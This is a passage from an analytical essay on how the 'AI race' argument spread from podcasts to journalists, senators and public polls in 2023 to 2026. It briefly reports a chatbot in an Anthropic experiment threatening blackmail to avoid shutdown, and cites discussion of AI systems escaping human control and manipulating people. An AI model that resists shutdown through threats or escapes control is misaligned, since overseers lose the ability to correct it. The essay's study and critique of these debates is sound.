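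Hagens asked whether wise groups would lose to narrow ones. Schmachtenberger had already said that they usually did, citing examples from the peoples Genghis Khan conquered to Tibet. He answered that agreements can prevent this if each side can be sure the others are not cheating. That is sensible, but it means that wisdom does little by itself. *What Might Have Been*, a reply to the interview on the blog How to Save the World, passes on a gloomier objection from pessimists such as the philosopher John Gray, who think no single species can have the kind of wisdom Schmachtenberger asks for. Schmachtenberger thinks that people in other cultures have lived more wisely and that modern societies train their members out of it, so he does not see the obstacle as biological.

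He also kept changing his diagnosis within a single conversation, tracing the metacrisis first to the pursuit of narrow goals, then to intelligence without wisdom and finally, following the physicist David Bohm, to a way of thinking in which people see the parts and miss the whole. These diagnoses overlap, but a government can change incentives far more easily than how people perceive the world.

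Schmachtenberger convinced Hagens that AI risk and the limits to economic growth were one problem. Hagens told him, "I owe you an apology", because for years he had thought AI was the smaller risk. Few listeners could have reached that view from "The AI Dilemma", in which Harris and Raskin hardly mentioned nature. Schmachtenberger said he was not an AI expert. He sent listeners to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and to Robert Miles's explanatory videos, so his audience also learned about the older arguments for AI risk.

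### Could AI help people coordinate?

Schmachtenberger also argued that AI might help competitors escape their traps. He told Hagens that people designing a democracy today would not build the one of 1776. They might use digital identities, cryptographic proof of where information came from, and AI to combine the opinions of many citizens. He rejected letting markets control AI, because the hidden costs would keep growing. He also rejected having one central AI track every cost and manage the economy, because nobody could check its power. The third attractor would be a new kind of institution that coordinates the whole world and still has checks and balances. This is clearer than his earlier descriptions, although he gave no example of such an institution.

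Harris and Raskin presented a more optimistic version on The Joe Rogan Experience in December 2023. According to the summary in Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, they imagined benign counterparts to Raskin's manipulative AlphaPersuade, such as an "Alpha treaty" and an "Alpha coordinate", which would discover thousands of negotiating moves that no human had tried. They also cited a real example: Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, was using AI to write statements that people on opposite sides could accept.

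The imagined programs would be hard to build. AlphaGo could learn from millions of games because every game of Go has fixed rules and a winner. There is no agreed way to score a treaty, and the two sides may disagree for decades about whether it was good.

Tang's method is more realistic, but it solves a different problem, helping people who disagree or think they do. The two AI companies already agree that 3 points each is better than 2. They need a way to catch and punish a company that cheats. An AI that searched satellite images and company records for secret work could help catch cheating, and would be more useful in a trap than an AI that writes fair statements. Cheats could also use AI to hide their work, so the benefit depends on whether AI helps more with detecting secret work or hiding it.

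### Moloch without the metacrisis

The two biggest podcasts to carry the race argument in 2023 did not use the word "metacrisis" or gave it no importance. On 13 April, Lex Fridman published a nearly three-hour interview with Tegmark, who was promoting an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Tegmark used Moloch to explain why the heads of AI companies keep racing even though many of them worry about where the race leads.

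Tegmark probably did not take the name Moloch from Schmachtenberger. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had released a conversation with Boeree about Moloch four weeks earlier, and AI researchers had been reading Alexander's essay since 2014. Fridman also knew the idea, because he had interviewed both Boeree and Schmachtenberger.

Tegmark's worries were also more technical. He said developers were ignoring precautions that researchers had once considered obvious by teaching AI systems to write code, connecting them to the internet and letting them interact with each other, and that AI had already learned from social media how to manipulate people. Companies gain something from each of these steps, so competition is a plausible reason for them. He also complained that technology companies had more influence over politicians than politicians had over them, and mentioned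 the lobbying against the European Union's AI law. But he thought enough public pressure could slow the race, once every country understood that an AI beyond anyone's control would be bad for all of them. He called for a coordinated pause without making it conditional on a new economic system.

Harris and Raskin kept more of the theory when they spoke to Rogan. Harris had appeared on the show with Schmachtenberger two years earlier, and he still used some of Schmachtenberger's vocabulary. He and Raskin called AI "omni use", the term Schmachtenberger had used with Boeree and Hagens, and used his example of economic growth to criticize the pursuit of narrow goals. They also said that a civilization collapses when its picture of the world moves too far from "base reality".

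Schmachtenberger's two bad futures also came up in the interview, one as a virus made with freely available AI and the other as a few companies or governments with enormous power. The guests concluded that people must either slow down or invent a kind of government they can trust. Harris was therefore already thinking about both dangers more than a year before he presented them at TED as chaos and dystopia. But Deciphr AI's long summary does not include "metacrisis" or "attractor", so a listener who liked these ideas would not have known what to search for.

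| Interview in 2023 | Explanation of the race | What pursues too narrow a goal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmachtenberger and Boeree | Moloch | Capitalism | International cooperation, a third attractor |
| Tegmark and Fridman | Moloch | Anyone who pursues one goal for too long | A coordinated pause |
| Schmachtenberger and Hagens | Multipolar traps, optimists who move first | Human intelligence without wisdom | Agreements, then new institutions |
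| Harris, Raskin and Rogan | Competition for market dominance | Social media, economic growth | Coordination, liability, a public movement |

As the theory became less detailed, the proposed remedies became more familiar. On Rogan's show, Harris and Raskin asked for a movement like the one against nuclear weapons, and for laws that would make companies pay for the harm they cause. They also wanted companies to compete to build AI that defends society, for example by finding weaknesses before criminals do. A listener could support all of these measures without rejecting capitalism. Yet Harris and Raskin called the problem "the largest coordination problem in humanity's history".

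### Harris's interviews in 2025 and 2026

Harris kept giving long interviews, and his account of the race changed. In March 2023 he had described companies hurrying to release chatbots. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he told the British podcaster Steven Bartlett that the companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence, not chatbots. He summed up their ambition as "first dominate intelligence and use that to dominate everything else", and said that whoever got there first could win in business, science and war. The quickest way there, he said, was for the companies to automate their own research. OpenAI had a few thousand employees, but a company with an AI researcher could copy it 100 million times.

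Raskin gave the same reason in *The race no one can win*, a later Masters of Scale interview: "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI." The leader's advantage might therefore grow until nobody could catch up.

This belief, whether or not it is correct, makes the trap much harder to escape. In the two-company game, rushing past a careful rival earns 4 points instead of 3, so a penalty of just over 1 point prevents it. If the winner took over the world economy, the prize might be worth 100 points. The penalty would then have to exceed 97, which few governments could impose. Harris said that job losses, emissions and security risks look small to people who think the alternative may be living forever under a rival with worse values.

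His evidence for what they believe was mostly private. He said that many people at the top of the laboratories were his friends. Bartlett added that a billionaire he knew had friends who ran AI companies, and that some of them privately put the chance of disaster well above 5% but felt unable to stop. He admitted that he usually heard such things secondhand. Listeners could not check any of this, and a chief executive has a motive to say in private that competition leaves no choice, since that excuses the decision to continue. The spending is public, but it fits both a belief in a huge prize and a more ordinary hope of selling a profitable product.

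The proposed remedies became more specific. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of another interview, lists the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for checking that countries comply with an AI agreement. The agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites and count the material there. Harris's 2023 call for a negotiated agreement had not included this kind of verification. AI is harder to inspect than uranium, though the largest data centres are easy to see. Harris also made his case in episode 469 of Making Sense, the podcast of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, who is not related to him.

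Harris returned to Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, in March 2026, two days before the cinema release of *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears. He began with a joke report from a future in which America and China had signed an agreement on AI and he had become a painter in Bali. He then explained how he and Raskin had prepared "The AI Dilemma". They had interviewed about a hundred people and given the presentation in San Francisco, New York and Washington to contacts that included national security officials.

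The environment came back into the argument in Harris's interview with Hagens. Harris described technology as a layer on top of society and nature that can damage both, and said humane technology must not harm what it depends on. This closely resembles Schmachtenberger's warning about consuming what we depend on. Hagens had met several senior people at AI companies and liked them, but found them "biophysically clueless" about the energy and metals behind their work. Harris agreed, and said many of them expected AI to invent a cure for climate change. The subject suited Hagens's audience, so its return may reflect the choice of host more than any change in Harris's views.

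Harris also argued that the risks should come first because they can cancel the benefits, but not the reverse. An AI that cures cancer does not stop another AI from escaping human control, he said, but an AI that escapes could destroy a world in which people no longer die of cancer. The cancer example is sound, but the general rule is too strong. An AI that designs vaccines reduces the danger from an engineered virus, and one that repairs software reduces the danger from hackers. A better rule would apply only to dangers for which nobody has a defence.

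### Paying online creators

By 2026, organizations worried about AI were paying to build audiences, which Boeree and Schmachtenberger had done by themselves. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced online creators, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe.

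ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays for videos on established channels. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

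Money and shorter videos change what the audience hears. A guest with three hours can explain why decent people build dangerous things, but the maker of a short video first has to stop people from scrolling. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, told the fellows about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade Research, starts conversations with strangers in bars by saying he thinks everyone might die. He advised the fellows to drop technical language.

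These messages are mostly about what AI might do, and viewers can understand them without knowing about the competition between companies. They may come away afraid of AI without having heard why the companies building it don't stop. Spartz was also competing for attention when he changed his title, much as Boeree's editors do when they choose frightening headlines.

The campaign has critics on several sides. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks money from both camps has polarized the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

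ControlAI paid for an episode of Hank Green's popular channel SciShow, but Green only partly agreed with his sponsor. He said that he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

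## How the race argument reached the news and lawmakers

Few senators or news editors have time for a long interview. In early 2023 the Center for Humane Technology took the race argument to such people in person, and then to television and newspapers. Others were independently making a similar argument. The table lists the year's main events in order.

| 2023 | The Center | Others |
|---|---|---|
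| February | | Google and Microsoft announce rival chatbots |
| Early March | Briefing in New York | |
| 9 March | "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco | |
| 21 March | | Senator Michael Bennet writes to five companies and cites Harris |
| Late March | Interview on NBC Nightly News | |
| 24 March | Podcast version of the talk, and an essay in The New York Times | |
| 26 March | | Senator Chris Murphy's post about chemistry |
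| 29 March | | Open letter calling for a pause |
| 5 April | Video of the talk online | |
| 1 May | | Geoffrey Hinton explains why he left Google |
| June | Harris meets President Biden | Paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside |
| 13 September | Harris and Raskin at the Senate's AI Insight Forum | |

### The private briefings

The Center for Humane Technology wrote in its podcast notes that it had presented its slides to "heads of institutions and major media organizations" in New York, Washington and San Francisco. It wanted journalists to attend because it thought they were covering AI too narrowly, with stories about cheating on homework and stolen art. More than a hundred people from media, government, philanthropy and business attended in New York, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). Some of the people who would report on AI that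 spring had therefore heard the race argument before the public could.

The effect of such meetings is hard to trace because the Center published no guest list, and an editor or official who later spoke of an AI race had no reason to mention where the idea came from. The briefings may have had more influence than the public record shows, but the Center could also exaggerate it and no one could check.

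### Television, print and a senator's letter

Lester Holt gave Harris and Raskin a few minutes on NBC Nightly News to warn several million viewers about AI. Harris said the launch of ChatGPT had been "like firing the starting gun", because other companies now feared losing the race to Microsoft. He said the "race to deploy" then became a "race to recklessness", since nobody could release a product that fast and get it right.

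Holt asked whether a chief executive who did not want to be last could realistically pause. Harris agreed that it was unrealistic to ask one company to do this, and said the companies had to come together, as countries had done to ban above-ground nuclear tests. He made the full race argument without mentioning ecology, generator functions or attractors. Microsoft and Google sent NBC statements about guardrails and rigorous testing, but the parts NBC broadcast did not address Harris's point that competition leaves less time for tests.

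NBC also described the survey of AI researchers more accurately than Harris had in the talk. Holt reported that nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, which matches the question that 559 people answered. The podcast notes of 24 March returned to the stronger claim about losing control.

On the same day, Fortune (2023) reported, Harris and Raskin published an essay in The New York Times with Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. They used the aeroplane comparison again and argued that a race to dominate the market should not decide how fast companies release AI. The essay's larger idea came from Harari. Raskin had already credited him in the talk with the view that laws, nations and religions all depend on language, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. A machine that can tell persuasive stories could therefore interfere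 with any of them. This broad theory of civilization differs from Schmachtenberger's because the danger comes from what language models do rather than from rivalry.

The clearest early trace of the argument in an official document is a letter dated three days before the essay. Senator Michael Bennet (2023), a Democrat from Colorado, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap about the risks of chatbots for children. He described Raskin's test of Snapchat's chatbot and a second case, in which the chatbot told a user posing as a child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. For both he cited a Twitter post of 10 March in which Harris wrote, "The AI race is totally out of control." The letter repeated the Center's example 11 days after that post.

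Bennet also wrote that companies had "rushed" to add AI to their products after ChatGPT, and that the "race to deploy" it must not come at the expense of children. But only two of his 17 footnotes refer to Harris. Most of the others cite company announcements and news reports, including a Washington Post reporter's test of the same chatbot, so he could have described a race without Harris. Bloomberg's *Chatbots' 'Alarming' Output Prompts US Senator to Query Tech Giants on Safety* (2023), a report on the letter, also began with companies speeding up their releases.

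Bennet used the vocabulary of the race argument but not all of its reasoning. He did not claim that a company would lose by slowing down, or that only an agreement could help. He asked each company separately what safety features it had, whether it had assessed the harm to younger users before release, and how many employees worked on safe deployment. Those are the right questions if a company is free to be more careful. Six weeks later, in Axios' *Sen. Michael Bennet on AI, TikTok and more* (2023), he said the replies he had just received "run the gamut".

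### How a chemistry claim reached a senator

One claim from the talk spread further than the speakers probably intended. According to the transcript, they told the San Francisco audience that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that researchers had discovered this only about a week earlier. They said ChatGPT was better at chemistry than many AIs trained specifically for it, and that its makers had therefore given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas with supplies from a hardware shop.

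On Sunday 26 March, two days after the podcast came out, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had built chemistry into the model or programmed it to learn the subject. According to Murphy, it "decided to teach itself" and then offered its knowledge to anyone who asked. He ended with "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Gizmodo (2023) reproduced the whole post.

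The evidence that Murphy got this from Harris and Raskin is good but incomplete. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cites one unnamed source with close knowledge of the situation, who said the post came from the Center's presentation. The timing fits, and so does the content, because the talk also combined self-teaching, chemistry and release to the public in a single example. Murphy does not seem to have named his source, so it is unclear whether he attended a briefing, heard the podcast or got the claim from his staff.

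Harris had told his audience that he was not saying the models had minds or goals of their own, but Murphy described ChatGPT as making a decision. The talk's wording had made this mistake more likely, since "silently taught themselves" already sounds like something a person would do in secret.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that "Every sentence is incorrect." *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023) explains that ChatGPT's developers trained it on a huge amount of text, much of it about chemistry, and that it builds a statistical model of that text. It does not decide to learn anything. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that ChatGPT answers the public's questions about chemistry because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so. Her correction matters most for policy, because the claim that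 ChatGPT "made its knowledge available" leaves nobody to blame, when lawmakers could be questioning OpenAI.

Murphy answered that it was easy and fun to "terminology shame" policymakers, and that he was pretty sure he had the premise right. According to Mitchell, he also said he knew AI did not learn like a human, had been using shorthand, and was not talking about AI destroying humanity. He accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, since she and many of the other critics strongly favoured making technology companies more transparent and accountable.

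The critics were right that the model had not decided to learn chemistry, and that a model trained on chemistry texts learns chemistry from them. But Mitchell went too far in rejecting every sentence. OpenAI had trained the model to predict text in general, so it was reasonable to say that nobody had programmed it to learn complicated chemistry. The talk's useful point, that developers may not know what a model can do until after its release, still holds. Calling the model's chemistry "research-grade" was a much worse exaggeration. Chemists gave introductory problems to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and it solved 10% of those about salts and none of those about titration, a standard laboratory measurement. GPT-4 did better, and a few simple prompts and a calculator corrected the remaining errors.

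Murphy's post repeated a frightening example of what AI could do but didn't mention the race as the reason companies had released it so fast. Two years later he gave that explanation himself, in an essay quoted by Perrigo (2025) in *TIME100 AI 2025*. He wrote that the leading companies were racing to deploy artificial general intelligence "in order to beat each other to the market". He also accused them of "fraud", whereas Harris had told the executives that they were in the race against their will. By 2025 the idea was so common that nobody can tell from Murphy's wording where he had learned it.

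### Carriers outside the Center

Business reporters attributed the AI race to ordinary competition for customers, above all in internet search, where Google had a large business to lose. When Microsoft presented the new Bing in February, Nadella announced that a race was starting. Bennet's footnotes include a Bloomberg article of 8 March, the day before the San Francisco talk, about Google's plan to catch up with ChatGPT by putting AI into everything. Journalists could take this account of the race directly from the companies, and nothing suggests that they took it from Schmachtenberger or Boeree.

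The open letter from the Future of Life Institute made the race argument much more prominent. It is dated 22 March, but the institute released it a week later. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes its central claim, that AI developers were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the labs did not agree quickly.

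The letter described a race without explaining what drove it, but its call for a joint pause shows that the signatories had competitive pressure in mind, since no company would fall behind if all of them paused. This proposal also went further than Harris and Raskin's request for slower public release. The two efforts shared supporters. Harris, Harari and Steve Wozniak, who had introduced "The AI Dilemma", all signed the letter.

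The link to the metacrisis is weaker. The institute had worked on risks from advanced AI since 2014 and did not need Schmachtenberger's work to know that laboratories compete. The letter's organizers knew the name Moloch, as their podcast with Boeree shows, but they left it out of the letter, which was meant for a general audience.

Some researchers who wanted regulation objected to the letter. Mitchell agreed with parts of it but refused to sign because she thought it exaggerated what the models could do. She quoted a statement that Bender wrote with her co-authors on an earlier paper about language models: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Bender and her co-authors wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. Such laws might also weaken the race, since they could bind all companies equally,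 but their supporters could argue for them without the idea of a trap.

A day after the letter came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that a pause was not enough, because nobody knew how to control superhuman AI. Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning, and she answered that the government had a "comprehensive process in place". The danger Yudkowsky described does not depend on a race. Officials and viewers heard his argument and the race argument in the same week, and either could have made them worried about AI.

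Geoffrey Hinton's warning carried authority because his research on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, had made him one of the most respected people in the field. He left Google so that he could speak freely, and The New York Times published his reasons on 1 May. *Is the AI Wolf Really at the Door*, a newsletter essay written that week, concluded that the "breakneck competition" between Google and Microsoft drove his concern. Hinton thought Google had been careful with its technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and threatened Google's search business.

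Hinton was describing the same two-company game, and he had worked for one of the companies, Google, for ten years. His account is better evidence about the companies than Harris and Raskin's talk because he had watched Google from inside, although he too was inferring a motive. He did not need metacrisis theory to make the argument. The same concern was also easier to accept from him. The newsletter's author, who had called the talk a "policy panic attack" a week earlier, wrote that people like Hinton had deep knowledge of their subject and wanted regulators to step in.

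Some of the most widely reported warnings did not mention competition. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of leading AI companies. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that the group had chosen the word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean many things. The statement gives no cause for the danger, which made it easier for competing executives to sign together. It also lists AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate risks, whereas Schmachtenberger would look for what they have in common.

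Three weeks later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named four sources of catastrophe: deliberate misuse of AI, an AI race, accidents inside organizations, and AI systems that escape control. They described two forms of the race, one between armies and one between companies. In both, they argued, competitors hand more decisions to AI and take less care because they fear falling behind. They also argued that competition, over time, favours the AI systems that are best at gaining influence, whether or not those systems are good for people.

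This comes closer to Schmachtenberger's theory than anything in the open letter, because it treats rivalry as a process that selects for harmful behaviour. But evolution and game theory are widely used ideas, and Hendrycks had published his own paper on natural selection among AIs that spring. The list is also structured differently from a theory of the metacrisis. Rivalry is one of four sources of danger, and the three researchers discuss accidents separately because a careless organization can cause a disaster without any rival. They thought the four could make each other worse, but they did not trace them to a single cause.

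### The charge of panic

Steven Levy, a veteran technology writer at Wired, heard the New York briefing and responded with an article called "How to Start an AI Panic". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him as writing that companies should be thoughtful in releasing AI, but that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". Levy accepted part of the Center's request but objected to the presentation. His objection was reasonable, since the talk opened with nuclear weapons and extinction.

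Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, questioned Harris about the survey of AI researchers after the briefing. According to the "panicmongers" article in The Daily Beast, she objected that the figure came from a single question with around 150 answers, and Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later he used the same survey in an essay in The New York Times. He left out the limitation he had accepted in conversation, this time for a much larger audience, which is harder to defend than the original mistake. Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about AI risk, called the essay's aeroplane analogy "wildly misleading".

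The article makes a broader but weaker accusation, that campaigners against social media turned to AI because it had become the more fashionable fear. Harris presented the talk about three weeks before the open letter came out, but the article dates it to a month after, which makes him look as though he was following a trend. The article also blames excessive caution for real losses, such as those from delays to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. That is a serious objection to a campaign against AI research, but the Center had asked for slower public release, which would cause far smaller losses.

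Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes about media coverage of technology, looked at the campaigners' incentives. In her Techdirt article, she called the worst kind of doomers those "whose AI panic is their product", since they make a living from it. The observation is fair, and Harris makes a similar point about the companies, that people who depend on attention tend to exaggerate. But an argument can be correct even if somebody earns money from it. Weiss-Blatt was calling 2023 "The Year of AI Panic" by 22 December, the date *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* gives for her article on the subject.

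Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, made the most severe accusation. He told VentureBeat after Murphy's post that he saw "an organized campaign of fear-mongering" aimed at the highest levels of power, and referred to a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes". He said he did not know who was behind it, but the description fits the Center's briefings. He thought that talk of sentient machines distracted from harm that automated systems were already doing, such as auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

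The Center had organized a campaign and said so openly. There is no good evidence that it wanted to hide existing harms, and the example Bennet took from it concerned a product children were already using. But politicians' attention is limited, and Murphy's post led to several days of unproductive argument about whether a chatbot can make decisions.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told Gizmodo that hype distracted people from AI's dependence on "a small handful of firms". She was concerned that so few companies could compete at all, whereas Harris's race argument was that they were competing too hard. A few companies would find it easier than many to agree to slow down, but their agreement could also protect them from new rivals.

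Other critics wanted less regulation. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, called the alarm a familiar "tech panic" and urged policymakers to pause in making new laws for generative AI. They agreed with Venkatasubramanian that the Center was spreading panic, but feared this would lead to too much regulation, whereas Venkatasubramanian expected it to delay regulation.

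Harris defended his tone in an interview that summer. Asked whether he was in the worried half of researchers, he did not give a number, but said that he did not want to alarm people and that "we have to have an honest assessment of the risk".

### "At the highest levels"

The Center for Humane Technology later claimed that "The AI Dilemma" had reached 3.6 million views, introduced concepts like "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, and informed policy discussions "at the highest levels", including briefings to governors.

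Business reporters and AI researchers had described an AI race before Harris and Raskin's talk, so the claim that the two introduced the idea is wrong. They more plausibly deserve credit for explaining to a wide audience why a company might stay in a race that worried its own employees.

The views also cannot explain the first reactions in Washington, because the Center for Humane Technology posted the video on 5 April, after Bennet's letter, Murphy's post and the open letter. In March the argument reached powerful people through private meetings, a Twitter post, a podcast and the press. Most of the 3.6 million views came later. Harris and Raskin also repeated the talk in person, at Summit at Sea in May and at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer.

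The Center did have access to the president. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) reported that Harris met President Biden in San Francisco on 20 June. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also attended. Before the meeting Biden told reporters that social media had "already shown us the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards", according to The Spokesman-Review. This sounds like Harris's lesson from humanity's "first contact" with AI. But Biden had said almost the same thing to his science advisers in April, and he had criticized social media companies in speeches before 2023. He might have heard the comparison from someone the Center had briefed, or he might have held a common opinion.

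Tristan Harris was one of eight experts at the meeting, according to MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*. The others included Joy Buolamwini, who studies discrimination by face recognition software, and Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford. The administration was consulting many groups. Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials had met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May (White House, 2023), and she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July (White House, *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, 2023).

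In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), Harris said that he had concentrated on truth, trust and democracy at the meeting, and that the group had not focused on specific regulatory proposals. He made the race argument when describing other conversations with officials. Talk of ethics would "get bulldozed by the incentives to deploy these technologies as fast as possible", he said, so companies should be liable for the harm their models do. He said that officials were discussing such proposals in depth.

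In September Harris took the race argument to the Senate, where he could present it to lawmakers in front of leaders of several companies in the race. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first AI Insight Forum in private on 13 September (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023, *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*). Harris, Barcay and Raskin recall in *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* that Harris and Raskin were invited speakers alongside Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, and that they criticized Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg.

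Outside the room, he repeated a line from the talk almost word for word. In Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he said that without something to mitigate the race between AI companies, "it will end in tragedy". He was encouraged that everyone present, including the chief executives, had raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government needed to get involved in regulating AI.

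The show of hands was weaker evidence than Harris hoped. Executives' support for regulation is consistent with his theory, since both companies in the two-company game should welcome a penalty that makes both of them test. But raising a hand for a law that nobody had written did not commit them to anything, and a large company may also favour rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to follow. Harris told Fox Business that they had not discussed specific regulatory agencies.

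The Center for Humane Technology's podcast notes on the Senate forum pointed listeners to "The Wisdom Gap", Harris's 2022 talk. The Center summarized it as an argument that the world's problems are growing and becoming more complex faster than people's ability to understand them. Listeners who followed the reference could find an argument close to the metacrisis, but there is no sign that the senators heard it.

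More than 150 experts took part in the forums, according to the Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who organized them. A later session, on 6 December, covered long-term risks and what Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, called "doomsday scenarios". Its speakers included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Malo Bourgon, who heads the institute that Yudkowsky founded. The Center was one of several sources on catastrophic risk available to senators, and one of the less technical.

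The Center's claim to have informed discussions at the highest levels is therefore true, but informing a discussion is a low standard. Evidence that it changed a decision would be a law or order adopting a remedy it had pressed for, and the remedy Harris mentioned most was liability. Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It did not make them liable for harm, and Congress passed no law that year that did.

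## What the public believed about the AI race

While Harris was trying to convince senators, pollsters conducted about 28 high-quality surveys of Americans' views on AI in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). Most respondents were worried about AI, and in most polls more people wanted it to slow down than to speed up. But people can hold both opinions without believing that competition prevents AI companies from slowing down, and those who do believe it may never have heard of Harris, Boeree or Schmachtenberger.

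### The rise in concern

The best evidence of a change comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the whole series.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
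| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change happened between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, and the beginning of August 2023. Sampling error cannot explain a jump of 14 points, since Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points and its earlier samples were larger. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech, but it used the same wording in 2022 and 2023.

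"The AI Dilemma", the open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and many people's first experience of a chatbot all fall within those eight months. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund studied 5,846 news articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They found that media attention to AI rose tenfold and that the articles associated AI more closely with danger. Their result concerns danger in general, so it doesn't show how many journalists blamed competition.

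Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose from 45% to 61% among people aged 65 and over, and from 29% to 42% among adults under 30. Podcast audiences are younger than average and television news audiences are older, so a much larger rise among older people would have suggested that the news, rather than podcasts, caused it. The rise was only three points larger among older people, which is too small a difference to favour either explanation.

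Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023, but concern among adults under 30 rose to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Worry about jobs probably explains much of the change among adults under 30, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

Pew's question is broad enough to cover anything from a bad customer-service chatbot to the end of the world. Other polls asked about catastrophe directly. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future. In July, 76% of voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Neither pollster had asked the same question before ChatGPT, so their figures cannot show a rise in concern.

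Answers about extinction also vary greatly with the wording. AI Impacts compared two surveys that asked for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 1% in one and 15% in the other. AI Impacts thinks people's real estimate must be well below 15%, because they rank AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when shown these dangers together. Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue.

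Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

### Why people wanted to slow down

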